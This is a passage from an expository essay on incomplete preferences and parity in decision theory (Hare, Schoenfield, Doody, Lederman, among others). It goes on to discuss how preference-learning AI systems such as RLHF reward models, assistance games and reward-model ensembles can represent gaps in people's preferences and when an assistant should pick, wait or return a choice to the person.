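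Applying the rule to gambles is harder, because the person may have firm preferences between jobs without knowing what those imply for a chance of one job or another. In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare describes a case in which two natural ways of extending preferences to gambles conflict. He starts from gaps that remain after a small improvement to either option, like the one between A and B.

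Suppose a coin toss that the person doesn't see puts one job in the left box and the other in the right. The job in the left box also gets a small income bonus, so that box holds either A+ or B+, where B+ is job B with the bonus, (4.2, 7). The person must choose a box without looking inside either.

| Box | Heads | Tails | Expected total at income weight 0.4 | Expected total at income weight 0.6 |
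| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | A+ | B+ | 5.48 | 5.72 |
| Right | B | A | 5.40 | 5.60 |

However the coin landed, the person can't rank the contents of the two boxes. The left box holds A+ and the right holds B if it landed heads, and the left holds B+ and the right holds A if it landed tails. Yet the left box has the higher expected total at every acceptable weight, by 0.08 to 0.12. The person may certainly take the left box, but there is a dispute over whether they must.

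Hare offers two arguments that they must. The first is that the bonus is a reason to take the left box, while every reason to take the right box, such as the chance of free evenings, is equally a reason to take the left. The second is a comparison with a simpler choice. Suppose there is only one box, a coin decides whether it holds A or B, and the person can take it with or without the bonus. Refusing the bonus would be silly. But the person is choosing between an even chance of A+ or B+ and an even chance of A or B, and the left and right boxes offer those same chances. If only the chances matter, the person must take the left box.

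Hare leans towards a theory called prospectism, under which a person may choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent completion of their preferences. The right box never does. Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) reaches the same verdict from a weaker principle. One gamble stochastically dominates another if two conditions hold:

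- For every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good.
- For some possible outcome, it gives a higher chance of something at least as good.

Each box gives a half chance of something at least as good as A and a half chance of something at least as good as B. But the left box also gives a half chance of something at least as good as A+, and the right box gives none.

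### The case for taking either box

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues that we calculate expected value because we care about outcomes and don't know which choice will produce the better one. In Schoenfield's example, a donor must deliver cash to one of two charities that are on a par, a meals programme and a school arts programme. One is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is where. A traveller with a heavy suitcase wants a lift east. The lift works like the bonus in the left box. Still, the donor knows that going east won't produce a better result than going west, whichever charity is in the east. Schoenfield concludes that the donor may go either way, and that a theory requiring them to go east has an "expected-value fetish".

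Under this argument, someone may ignore the lift only if they are certain that the charities are on a par. If one charity might be better, or the two might be exactly equal, Schoenfield agrees that a sensible theory would recommend giving the lift. An assistant will seldom be certain that a person's jobs are on a par, because no question it could ask will reliably distinguish parity from ignorance.

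*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) defends the same freedom with a principle called Competitiveness. It permits an option if, however the world turns out, the person won't prefer what an alternative would have given them. It permits the right box because the person doesn't prefer A+ to B or B+ to A.

Bales and colleagues answer Hare's argument from reasons with a case about clothes. A charity tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the charity puts a casual-shop voucher in the left box, a suit-shop voucher in the right box, and a free suit in both. If it lands tails, the vouchers are swapped and there is no suit. Either way, the right box also gets a dollar. The person choosing between the boxes has a strong desire for the suit together with the casual voucher, and only the left box can contain both. Each box offers the same chance of each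 voucher and of the suit, so counting the reasons one by one favours the right box because of the extra dollar, which is clearly the wrong answer. The case shows that we can't always separate an outcome into parts and count them. It isn't an objection to stochastic dominance, which compares whole outcomes and doesn't favour the right box here.

They also doubt that the single box supports prospectism. We would take the bonus there at any odds, because it improves whatever the box contains. With two boxes, prospectism requires taking the left one only when the odds are close to even. In the jobs example, the chance that A is in the left box has to be between 42.5 and 55 percent. If a die puts A there only on a six, the left box leads by 5.75 to 5.13 at an income weight of 0.4, but the right box leads by 5.87 to 5.45 at 0.6. Prospectism therefore permits either. People rarely face odds this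 well balanced with a bonus this small, so the dispute will seldom affect a real choice.

Another argument for permitting either box is that the person may defer to their better-informed self, who could see into both boxes and would have no preference. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that we can't defer to every attitude we know we would have. Suppose someone will get job A and can choose whether a raise comes with it on heads or on tails. They should be indifferent between these gambles, even though they know they will prefer one of them once they learn how the coin landed.

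They also dispute Schoenfield's claim that a concern for outcomes leaves both choices open. People care about outcomes because of what those outcomes contain. The left box averages 6.2 on income against 6 for the right, and both average 5 on family time, so income favours the left box overall and family time favours neither.

### Four principles that can't all be true

Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, presents the puzzle as a conflict among four principles:

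1. If two gambles give the same outcomes with the same chances, a person should be indifferent between them. Without the bonus, this applies to the two boxes.
2. If one gamble gives a preferred outcome however the world turns out, a person should prefer it. So the left box with the bonus beats the left box without it.
3. Anyone who prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z should prefer X to Z.
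4. If one gamble never gives an outcome that a person likes less than what the other would have given, rationality doesn't require them to prefer the other.

The first three principles imply that the person must prefer the left box with the bonus to the right box, which contradicts the fourth. Any theory that permits gaps therefore has to reject one of the four. Doody observes that the first and the fourth come from opposite views about whether it matters which outcome goes with which state of the world, so people who hold either view will readily reject the other view's principle.

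Francis and Gustafsson try to break this deadlock by deriving what they need of the first principle from assumptions that don't involve gaps. Suppose job D scores (2, 2), which is worse than A and B on both counts. If someone will get A on one side of a fair coin and D on the other, they shouldn't care which side is which, and the same goes for B and D. Now replace the coin with three equally likely tickets:

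| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | D |
| 2 | D | B | A |
| 3 | B | D | A |
| 4 | B | A | D |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping D with A or B. Under the sure-thing principle, we can ignore any ticket on which two gambles give the same job, so the person should be indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, they should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give D on ticket 3, so we can ignore that ticket too. That leaves a choice between getting A on ticket 1 and B on ticket 2, or B on ticket 1 and A on ticket 2. The person should therefore not mind which box holds which job, and the bonus is then a reason to choose the left box.

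Anyone who holds that the right box is permissible has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or the claim about A and D. Rejecting the claim about A and D would mean giving up ordinary reasoning about chances, even for jobs the person can easily rank. Doody thinks defenders of the fourth principle should reject transitivity instead, and admits that this could expose them to money pumps. It would also weaken their reason for believing in the gap, because the small-improvement argument uses transitivity to show that A and B aren't tied. They could reject transitivity only for gambles, but they would then have to explain why it holds for jobs and not for chances of jobs.

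Prospectism also faces a difficulty. In Doody's version, one box contains a ski holiday, the other contains a beach holiday, and one of them also contains $20. The person can pay $2.50 to get the box with the money for certain. Or they can roll a die, which gives them that box free on any number from 2 to 6 and the other box on a 1. Paying leaves them with a certain $17.50, while the die gives $16.67 on average, and both options give each holiday half the time, so prospectism requires them to pay. But on five rolls out of six, they will have paid for a box they could have had free. On the remaining roll, paying gets them one holiday plus $17.50 instead of the other holiday, and they don't prefer the first to the second. Doody's *Parity, prospects, and predominance* objects to prospectism on similar grounds.

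A prospectist can answer that the fee is insurance. If the holiday were certain and only the $20 were at risk, paying $2.50 to avoid a one in six chance of losing it would be a good deal, because the average loss is $3.33. But the fee is still somewhat odd as insurance. Ordinary insurance pays out when something happens that the buyer minds, whereas someone who skips this fee never ends up with anything they like less than what paying would have given them.

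### Preferring a gamble to a job that neither prize beats

When the prizes don't match, a set of utilities can lead someone to prefer a gamble to a certain option without preferring either of the gamble's prizes to that option. Suppose someone refuses to trade income for family time at any rate, so their preferences are represented by two utility functions, one for income and one for family time. They can take a certain job that scores (4, 4) on the two functions, or toss a coin between jobs that score (10, 0) and (0, 10). The toss has an expected score of 5 on each function, against 4 for the certain job, so by the rule of unanimity they prefer the toss. Yet they prefer neither of the jobs in the toss to the certain job, because one leaves no family time and the other provides no income.

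Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, argues that this person shouldn't prefer the coin toss to the job they would be giving up. Negative Dominance is the principle that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to at least one outcome of the other. Preferring the toss would violate this principle, because it can only lead to one of the two extreme jobs, and the person prefers neither to the job they would be giving up.

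When preferences are complete, Negative Dominance is hard to deny. If no outcome of a gamble is better than any outcome of the alternative, then every outcome of the alternative is at least as good as every outcome of the gamble, so the alternative must be at least as good overall. This reasoning fails when preferences are incomplete, because one outcome can fail to be better than another without the other being at least as good. Lederman thinks the principle is just as plausible in that case.

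The conflict extends beyond those two utility functions. Every set of utilities satisfies the independence axiom, and Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is incompatible with independence, given a rich enough range of outcomes and natural assumptions about which trades a person can't rank. Lederman rejects independence and shows that the remaining theory is consistent and still includes stochastic dominance. Someone who accepts this theory can therefore prefer the left box, because it might give A+, which they prefer to the A that the right box might give. Negative Dominance doesn't require both outcomes to occur when the coin lands on the same side.

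The same problem affects the person in the jobs example, who prefers a coin toss between A and B to the compromise job C but can't rank C against either job. If all three jobs are on offer, they can always toss a coin between A and B, so an assistant that applies unanimity to gambles will tell them to turn down C and toss. Many people would take C anyway, because it is sure to be reasonable on both counts. This may be risk aversion, which different utility functions could represent. But Lederman shows that allowing for attitudes to risk doesn't remove the general conflict. The assistant should treat the person's choice of C as a sign that it has recorded their attitude to gambles wrongly, and should not lecture them about independence.

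Francis and Gustafsson think the mistake lies in Negative Dominance. In their example, someone chooses between a plain pay package of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and a mystery package that is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days. The plain package is better than that average on both counts, so someone who values every extra dollar equally and every extra day equally should prefer it. But suppose they think a day of holiday could reasonably be worth anything from $1,000 to $4,000. At $4,000 a day, the outcome with 55 days is better than the plain package, and at $1,000 a day, the outcome with 5 days is. They therefore don't prefer the plain package to either outcome of the mystery package, and their preference violates Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson call the principle an "overall-ranking fetish",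 and the other camp also accuses theirs of a fetish.

Their example is persuasive because we can see where the preference comes from. It is even more persuasive when choices repeat and their results add up. Suppose (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) describe ways to spend a week. Someone who alternates the two extreme weeks for 50 weeks gets (250, 250), while someone who always takes the compromise gets (200, 200). Negative Dominance allows them to prefer the alternating plan, because they prefer its outcome. A person who applied the principle separately each week would have no reason to leave the compromise. Lederman's point that people live with outcomes, not averages, has more force for a single choice of career, where nothing averages out.

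Keeping independence means giving up Negative Dominance, the idea that a preference for a gamble must come from preferring something it might deliver. If we keep Negative Dominance instead, we have to give up the usual formula for gambles. An assistant could then still use a set of utilities to record preferences among jobs when no risk is involved, but it would have to ask about risky choices separately.

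### How much this counts against gaps

None of these conflicts arises when preferences are complete. If the person settled on any single income weight, they would prefer the left box and the four principles would agree. This could reasonably count in favour of completeness, and Francis and Gustafsson say it is far from clear that rationality permits gaps. But as with money pumps, any acceptable weight would avoid the problem, so we can't use the conflicts to work out which completion suits the person.

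Keeping the gap is also less of a problem than it seems from the number of puzzles. It requires giving up a principle, but in most of these cases an assistant can act without deciding which one. Both camps permit taking the left box. Neither forbids tossing the coin instead of taking (4, 4), since Negative Dominance rules out only a requirement that the person prefer the toss. So an assistant can usually choose an option that every acceptable weight favours, as long as it doesn't report the choice as a preference the person has expressed.

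Doody's die is an exception for anyone who accepts a stronger principle that Bales and colleagues also find attractive. If some options pass their test and others fail, this principle requires choosing one that passes. The die passes and paying the $2.50 fails, so the person must roll. But Francis and Gustafsson show that a closely related principle leads in circles. Suppose three gambles give these jobs on tickets 1, 2 and 3:

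- Gamble X gives A+, B, A.
- Gamble Y gives A, A+, B.
- Gamble Z gives B, A, A+.

X gives a better job than Y on ticket 1, and the person can't rank the jobs X and Y give on the other two tickets, so the principle favours X over Y. It likewise favours Y over Z, and Z over X. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden finds the same fault in dominance principles that say "not worse" where they should say "at least as good", and argues that this fault undermines several arguments about choosing under parity and uncertainty. Competitiveness avoids the problem because it only permits options and never requires one. A defender of gaps can therefore keep the freedom to take either box, but must either give up the stronger principle or accept cyclic choices between pairs of gambles.

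### When to pick, wait or hand the choice back

Picking makes sense when the choice matters too little to justify a delay, when the person can easily undo the result, or when they have asked the assistant to choose. An assistant booking a hotel room for tonight should first rule out any hotel the person likes less than another available one, and then take any that remains. It can toss a coin or take the first on the list. If only some of the remaining rooms are refundable, it may be better to book one of those, because the person can then overrule the assistant.

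Keeping both options open makes sense when the gap is what Sen calls tentative and something that would close it is expected. In the earlier case, job A's income depends on whether the employer wins a contract. With the weight on income settled at 0.5, A totals 6 if the employer wins and 5 if not, while B totals 5.5. A person who waits for the news can take A after a win and B after a loss. If the chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7, waiting gives an expected total at least 0.15 higher than choosing now, so they should wait if the delay itself reduces the total by less than that.

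If the weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the case for paying to wait is weaker. At 0.4 the person would take B whatever the news, and at 0.6 they would take A, so at either weight they would be paying for a delay that doesn't change their choice. Waiting is also an option, so the basic rule applies to it. If both offers lapse on Friday, waiting until Saturday leaves the person with nothing, like Buridan's ass.

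An assistant should return important, hard-to-reverse choices to the person if there is time to ask. One reason, from Sen, is that people can care about the process of choosing, including who does it, regardless of which job is better. Someone may be content with either A or B and still mind very much that an assistant accepted one for them. The assistant can still narrow the options as far as the person's preferences allow. From A, A+, B and the job at (5, 3), it should present A+ and B, explain that one pays more and the other leaves more time, and say that the preferences the person has shared don't favour either.

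## AI systems that learn from forced choices

An assistant can return the choice between jobs A+ and B to the person only if its model of that person leaves the two jobs unranked. The usual training methods can't produce such a model, because they rely on questions that don't allow the answer "I can't rank these" and then fit a formula that can't represent that answer.

### From picks to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two outputs and pick one. Developers use the picks to fit a reward model, which gives every output a score, and then train the AI system to produce outputs with high scores. The usual link between picks and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

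P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(x) − V(y))))

V is an option's score, and β measures how closely picks follow scores. If two options have the same score, the person is expected to pick each half the time. The larger the difference in scores, the more often the person is expected to pick the higher-scoring option.

Suppose the person in the jobs example answers each of three questions 100 times. Between A+ and A, they always pick A+. Between A and B, they use whichever acceptable weight is on their mind, and they pick each 50 times. Between A+ and B, they pick A+ 60 times. The table compares these picks with what the best-fitting scores predict.

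| Pick | Times in 100 | Prediction from the fitted scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A+ over A | 100 | 85 |
| A+ over B | 60 | 75 |
| B over A | 50 | 65 |

The scores rank A+ first, B second and A third. Nobody chose this completion, which for these three jobs matches an income weight between 0.488 and 0.5. To make the scores fit, the formula also has to predict that the person will carelessly pick A over A+ 15 times in 100, which they would never do. If the developers had asked only about A and B, the two jobs would have had equal scores, and any raise would have broken the tie.

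Since the 1960s, statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry formula to allow ties, but a tie still means that two scores are close. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that Bradley–Terry and similar formulas are a special case of a richer model of the person. The formulas apply only when a person is never undecided and what they want in one case never depends on what happens in other cases.

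### A rational person who looks careless

The mistaken impression of carelessness matters if an AI system uses it to decide whether to consult the person. Benavoli and colleagues study this in a version of the assistance game. A robot first learns about a person's utility function from a list of their choices. It then considers replacing the status quo with a new option. It can make the change at once, do nothing, or defer, in which case the person either allows the change or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person. If the person has a single utility function, the robot's best action depends on two things:

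| | Robot is certain of the utility function | Robot is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person never makes mistakes | Deferring does as well as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never best | Depends on the size of the mistakes and the uncertainty |

A robot that is certain has nothing to learn by asking, so the person's mistakes can only make things worse.

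Benavoli and colleagues then consider a person who makes no mistakes but has two utility functions. When forced to choose between options that the two functions rank differently, this person combines the functions using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Let d₁ and d₂ be the advantage of x over y on each function, let t be the average weight on the first, and let τ be the spread of the weights. Then, if the spread is small,

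P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This looks like the formula for someone with one utility function who makes random mistakes. The difference is that the apparent mistakes are largest when the two values pull in opposite directions.

The 60 picks of A+ over B in the first table come from this formula. The average weight is 0.5 and the spread is 0.05, so about 95 percent of the weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6. A+ leads both A and B by an average of 0.1. Against A, d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0, so the lead is 10 times the apparent noise and A+ always wins. Against B, d₁ is 4.2 and d₂ is −4, so the lead is about a quarter of the apparent noise and A+ wins 60 percent of the time.

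Suppose the robot has learned the average income weight of 0.5 and is certain of it. The person has job B, which the robot could swap for A+. The robot estimates that swapping at once is worth 5.6. If it defers, it expects the person to allow the swap 60 percent of the time and otherwise keep B, which is worth 5.5. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 5.56, so the robot makes the swap without asking. This calculation counts every refusal as a mistake, but someone who refuses at an income weight of 0.4 is keeping a job worth 5.8 instead of taking one worth 5.08.

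Forced choices don't always stop a robot from deferring, because it may still be uncertain about the utility function. Benavoli and colleagues recommend methods that keep track of this uncertainty. In their 1,000 simulated games, a robot that relied on a single best estimate never deferred. But uncertainty is only a temporary safeguard for a person with a gap in their preferences. As forced answers accumulate, the robot can estimate the average weight more precisely, so it has less reason to ask even though the gap remains.

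The main proposed remedy is to let people say that they can't choose, and to learn more than one utility function. In one simulation, two functions were recovered from 100 choices in which the person could keep several options. If the robot then rules out an action only when another is better on every function, it is always allowed to defer to a person who makes no mistakes, even when it is certain, but it isn't required to. Swapping B for A+ is also allowed, because A+ is better for income. A designer who wants the robot to ask before making such a swap has to add a rule requiring it.

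### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si describe a person as having several priorities, each with a weight and each able to rank the options by itself. When the person compares two options, the model adds up the weighted evidence for each side separately. There are three possible results:

- If the evidence for both sides together falls below a threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If there is enough evidence, but the difference between the sides is less than a certain share of the total, the person is in conflict.
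- Otherwise the person prefers the side with more evidence.

With equal weights on income and family time, the evidence is 2 points for A and 2 for B, which is a conflict. Replacing A with A+ makes it 2.1 to 2, which is still a conflict. If the required share is 20 percent, a job wins only when its evidence is at least 1.5 times the other's. The model then leaves undecided the same pairs of jobs as allowing any income weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would.

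Here, "indifferent" means that little is at stake between the options, even if they are not exactly equal. The evidence for A+ over A is only 0.1 points, so any higher threshold would classify the person as indifferent between them, although they firmly prefer A+.

Flanigan and Si tested how much forced answers worsen a learner's choices by simulating decisions about which of five candidates should receive something scarce. Each candidate had five features, and the learner estimated how much weight a simulated person gave to each, assuming the Bradley–Terry formula. When the person was undecided, they had to answer anyway, using one of three habits. The table gives the resulting loss in the learner's own choices, averaged over 40 sets of true weights. The average loss is a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest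 possible difference.

| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that favoured either candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Everyday choices were therefore only slightly worse. The learned weights were much less accurate, with errors of 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. They also reflected the person's way of coping with awkward questions, which a reader would mistake for part of the person's values. When people fell back on their most important priority, the learner gave that priority too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the learned weights shifted towards their own features in 35 runs.

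Flanigan and Si measure the losses against the weighted sum of all the person's priorities, but they don't claim that the person most prefers the option with the highest sum. Someone in conflict might accept several of the choices that count as losses. The figures show how far a learner can fall short on that sum, which isn't quite the same as how badly it serves the person.

### What "I can't decide" is worth

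The second set of simulations let people report that they were undecided. Such a report gives a learner a lot of information, because it means that the two sides nearly balance, which restricts the weights to a narrow range. A choice of A over B shows only that the evidence leans towards A.

Flanigan and Si compared learners that used these reports with two others. One was a standard Bradley–Terry learner, whose simulated subjects always answered, with exactly the kind of noise it expected. The other threw away every undecided answer. With both thresholds at 0.4, a middling level of indecision, the results were as follows (the largest possible error in the weights is 2):

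| Learner | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forces a choice | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The learner that used reports of indecision brought its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, a lower error than the forced-choice learner reached after 100. Forcing a choice did better only when indecision was most severe, and only because the simulated subjects could still resolve every conflict without bias. Discarding the undecided answers did worst because they don't occur at random, so removing them leaves a skewed sample of the person's judgments.

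A single "undecided" answer covering both conflict and indifference worked almost as well as two separate answers, so people didn't have to say why they were undecided. This allows simpler questionnaires, but the result concerns only how fast a system can learn the weights. Before an assistant tells a person what they prefer, it still needs to know whether they can't rank the options or are indifferent between them. It should also explain that answering "I can't rank them" will help it learn about other pairs but won't rank this one.

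The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Real people might say they are undecided too often to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. Their learner also chose the most informative question at each step, and the savings could be much smaller if the questions came at random. To find evidence that people feel undecided, they examined 20 interviews in which participants compared patients who needed a kidney. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign of indecision over three comparisons, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult. This hesitation could come from ignorance or discomfort as well as from a gap in their preferences.

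Sometimes people can't answer because the question leaves out something they care about. Suppose two goods will be divided between two people, and the respondent wants each person to get one. If asked only who should get the first good, the respondent can't say, because the answer depends on who gets the second. If one of the people is a relative, a slight preference for family will decide every forced answer. In an example of this kind, Flanigan and Si show that a standard learner would infer that the respondent cares only about family, and would give the relative both goods. They prove that in such a case no number of comparisons about single goods can reveal how much the respondent cares about equality. Allowing "I can't decide" as an answer doesn't help either, so they propose asking people to state their priorities in their own words and using those statements to interpret the comparisons.

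### Why keeping several objectives isn't enough

Many AI systems already work with several objectives, but Wang argues that neither of the two standard methods for doing so recognises gaps.

The first method adds the objectives together. A self-driving car's planning software, for instance, may combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single score for each possible path, using weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. As with any utility function, for any two paths, either one ranks above the other or they tie.

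The second method keeps the objectives separate and finds the Pareto front, the options that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, plotted trade-offs between aims such as fewer deaths and more equal access across regions, and left the choice among the best policies to policymakers. This is more open than a weighted sum, but a front doesn't show which trade-offs a person has settled and where their preferences have gaps. If the only two offers are B, at (4, 7), and a job at (5, 3), both are on the front because each is better in one respect, yet the person firmly prefers B. If someone else has a settled income weight of 0.5, A and B are both on the front although that person finds them exactly equal.

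Wang suggests an ensemble instead, drawing on Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison of a person with several permissible rankings to a jury. The AI system contains several reward models with slightly different weights, and it records a preference only when they all agree. This is a working version of the set of utilities. Here is how five models would compare the jobs, with income weights of 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6:

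| Pair | Models favouring the first | Models favouring the second | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 2 | 2 (and one tie) | Gap |
| A+ and B | 3 | 2 | Gap |
| A+ and A | 5 | 0 | A+ preferred |
| B and a job at (5, 3) | 5 | 0 | B preferred |
| A job at (9.5, 3) and B | 4 | 1 | Gap |

The ensemble passes the small-improvement test because the raise in A+ doesn't make all the models agree on how to rank A+ and B. A majority vote would have ranked A+ above B.

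The proposal depends on where the weights come from. If developers train several models on the same forced choices, each will estimate the person's average weight, and the models might end up at 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51. All three rank A+ above B, so the gap disappears. Any remaining disagreement will mostly reflect a shortage of data. Wang distinguishes uncertainty, where there is a correct weighting that nobody knows yet, from the cases the ensemble is meant for, where no single weighting is correct. To represent those cases, the models need to cover the range of weights the person accepts, including its ends. Without the model at 0.4, the ensemble above would wrongly record a preference for the job at (9.5, 3) over B.

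Finding that range requires people to report gaps, and Wang doubts that they can do so on a large scale. Respondents would have to distinguish incommensurability from ignorance and indifference, which takes conceptual training, and a small group of experts wouldn't represent the public. Wang seems too pessimistic about indifference, given how well Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects separated ties from gaps. The concern about ignorance is harder to dismiss, because people often can't detect their own ignorance. The ensemble is an untested conceptual proposal, and Wang expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

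Large language models can describe a choice as hard and explain why, but Wang argues that they are predicting text rather than weighing objectives of their own. Measuring how evenly a model spreads its predictions doesn't show whether it finds a choice hard, because ignorance and exact ties also produce an even spread. Whether the model itself finds the choice hard matters less for an assistant that acts for someone else. The assistant can ask the person, record the answer, and check an ensemble before it treats a preference as known.

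### Whether preferences are the right target

Better questions would improve a model of someone's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences shouldn't be the target. A preference orders two options without giving the reasons, so it is a poor guide to new cases. Suppose an assistant knows that a person prefers B to the job at (5, 3). If that's because they have young children, the preference may not last another ten years. But if they dislike office life, a better-paid job done from home might suit them well.

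On one account, people construct preferences from their values in three steps. They evaluate the options by each value separately, combine the values as far as they can, and then decide. The second step may leave some options unranked. A system that models all three steps can treat income and family time as separate values, leave options A and B unranked, and still predict that the person will choose one of them. Existing tools for this include rewards with several components and utilities expressed as intervals instead of single numbers.

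Preferences also change over time and across contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. They think a general assistant should instead follow standards for a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects.

Wang objects that such standards can also conflict, and may leave a system with the same hard choices. For example, honesty and kindness can require different answers, and the role of assistant may not settle which matters more. The proposal therefore doesn't get rid of gaps, but it can still improve how a system handles them, because a standard for assistants can forbid filling in a client's preferences without telling the client, which even an accurate ranking of jobs can't do.

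### Stopping to ask

A system that finds a gap could stop. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make choices for people, and proposes that designers build them to recognise hard choices, those between options on a par. The machine should then "halt its processing and await human input" (quoted in Wang).

People already take part in machine decisions by launching or aborting an autonomous weapon, supplying the weights for a formula, or answering questions when a system is uncertain about its reward function. In Chang's design, the person intervenes even when the machine isn't missing any information, because the options themselves don't determine the choice.

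Chang holds that, as far as the relation between the options is concerned, a coin toss is always permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never when the options are on a par. A designer cannot reliably distinguish parity from the other three by asking people questions or recording their choices. A machine that followed Chang's rule would therefore have to stop at every gap in a person's preferences, even for a trivial choice between toasters. Wang thinks it is fine to pick arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, and holds that whether arbitrary picking is permissible depends on how important the choice is. A machine can apply that test more easily, because people can tell it which choices matter to them.

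Wang also asks why machines need to recognise hard choices, when ordinary software has made decisions for decades without doing so. The best answer is Wang's own, that AI agents handle a wider range of decisions under less supervision, so a weakness that did little harm in a narrow program can now affect someone's career or medical care.

### The objection that a system must act anyway

One objection to leaving preferences incomplete is that it only postpones the problem. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that a system can represent conflicting values without ranking every option, but must still select an option when it acts. It can do this in three ways, and each seems to fail. An implicit weighting assumes a common scale, which the values lack. An arbitrary choice can't be said to follow human values. Deferring to people on every decision becomes impractical as the number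 of decisions grows.

An assistant can pick an option without ranking it above the others. It reintroduces a common scale only if it stores a weight that would justify the pick and reuses it in later choices.

When an assistant picks arbitrarily for one person, its choice is still limited to options that the person's preferences leave open. Arbitrariness is a stronger objection when a system makes similar decisions about many people. In one of Spizzirri's examples, a content moderation system has to balance free expression against users' safety. If it picked at random, it might remove one post and keep another just like it, and the person whose post was removed could fairly complain. Consistency matters in its own right in such cases, so the operator should adopt a public rule for them. The rule adds something to people's values, but they can see what it adds and argue against it.

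A system can defer to the person only on the choices that matter to them. How often it asks will also depend on how burdensome its designers think an interruption is. Benavoli and colleagues show that if every message to the person carries a penalty, a robot that treats a single utility function as certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. A designer who sets a high penalty for interruptions has therefore already decided some cases for the person.

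Wang considers a fourth possibility, in which the AI system resolves a hard choice by revising its own objectives, as people sometimes do. No existing technology does this the way people can, and Wang warns that this ability would make systems harder to control and interpret. The system also couldn't commit on the person's behalf.

The objection is strongest when a choice is important and there is no time to ask. Wang gives driving, automated trading, and some medical and military uses as examples. A car that handed control to its driver at every hard choice would defeat its purpose and create new dangers. In these cases someone does have to set the weights in advance, and asking the passenger solves only part of the problem. A passenger can say how much comfort to give up for a faster trip, but shouldn't set the risk to a cyclist alone. According to Wang, nobody claims that the weights engineers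 use today express a defensible ethical judgment about how to share that risk. The manufacturer or a regulator should publish the weights with reasons, and present them as a rule rather than as the passenger's preferences.
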